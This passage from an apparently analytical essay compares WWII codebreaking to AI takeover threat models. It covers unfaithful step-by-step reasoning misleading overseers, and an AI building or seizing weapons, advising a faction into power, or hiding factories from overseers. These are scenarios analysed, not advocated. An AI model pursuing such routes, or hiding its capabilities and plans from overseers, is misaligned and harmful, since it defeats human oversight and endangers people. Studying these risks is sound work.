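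Overseers of an AI may be in the Allies' position, since they can read its messages and examine some of its internal workings. Researchers have begun to find where a model represents particular kinds of information. Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step, but Martin and Mercer caution that this text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Overseers who trusted it completely could be misled, as the Germans were when they trusted Garbo's reports.

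### Could an AI produce its own force?

Ultra also shows that intelligence has little effect without the force to act on it, as in Freyberg's defeat on Crete. Ferris makes the same point about the whole war, and Laird warns against imagining that one secret capability can win a war. A company with a very capable AI but no army would be even less able than Freyberg to use what it knew.

This objection is weaker for a state that already has powerful weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals the position of a rival's nuclear submarines. They think it might also find every mobile missile launcher. A nuclear power that secretly knew this might believe it could destroy its rival's means of retaliation. The Allies also learned where enemy submarines were by reading Dönitz's orders, but they had to use that knowledge over years of fighting, while a nuclear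 attack might decide the outcome in a day.

An AI without weapons might also build or seize them. Bostrom's list of especially important abilities includes research that could create military force, and hacking that could steal money and equipment. Forethought describes a small group using AI to build autonomous weapons in secret, without human workers who might report it, or to take control of existing military robots. The group might need only part of a country's forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other troops from intervening. In a comment on Grace's summary, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might instead advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. Bletchley also had no forces of its own, but its intelligence helped the Admiralty decide where to send ships.

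These possibilities answer the claim that a superior intellect must remain powerless, but they do not show that it would succeed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, accepts that an AI might be far more intelligent than people but doubts that its power would grow in proportion. He asks whether its power over humans might be like an elephant's over a mouse, rather than a man's over a mouse. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which would make its work worth $10 trillion at the original prices. A project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same figure, so this objection weakens as AI budgets grow.

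Physical limits may matter more. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a new weapon can require slow experiments and a great deal of energy, and may fail when soldiers first use it. Martin and Mercer add that AI systems still have little ability to act directly on physical objects, though robots and drones are quickly changing this.

Building weapons would also make an AI's lead harder to keep secret. The British used decrypts to direct forces that the Germans already knew about, but an AI that needed its own factories and robots would have to hide them from satellites, suppliers and anyone who noticed unusual purchases. Its rivals or overseers would probably have their best chance of discovering the lead during this buildup. They would have a much poorer chance if the AI relied on an existing army whose commanders trusted its advice.
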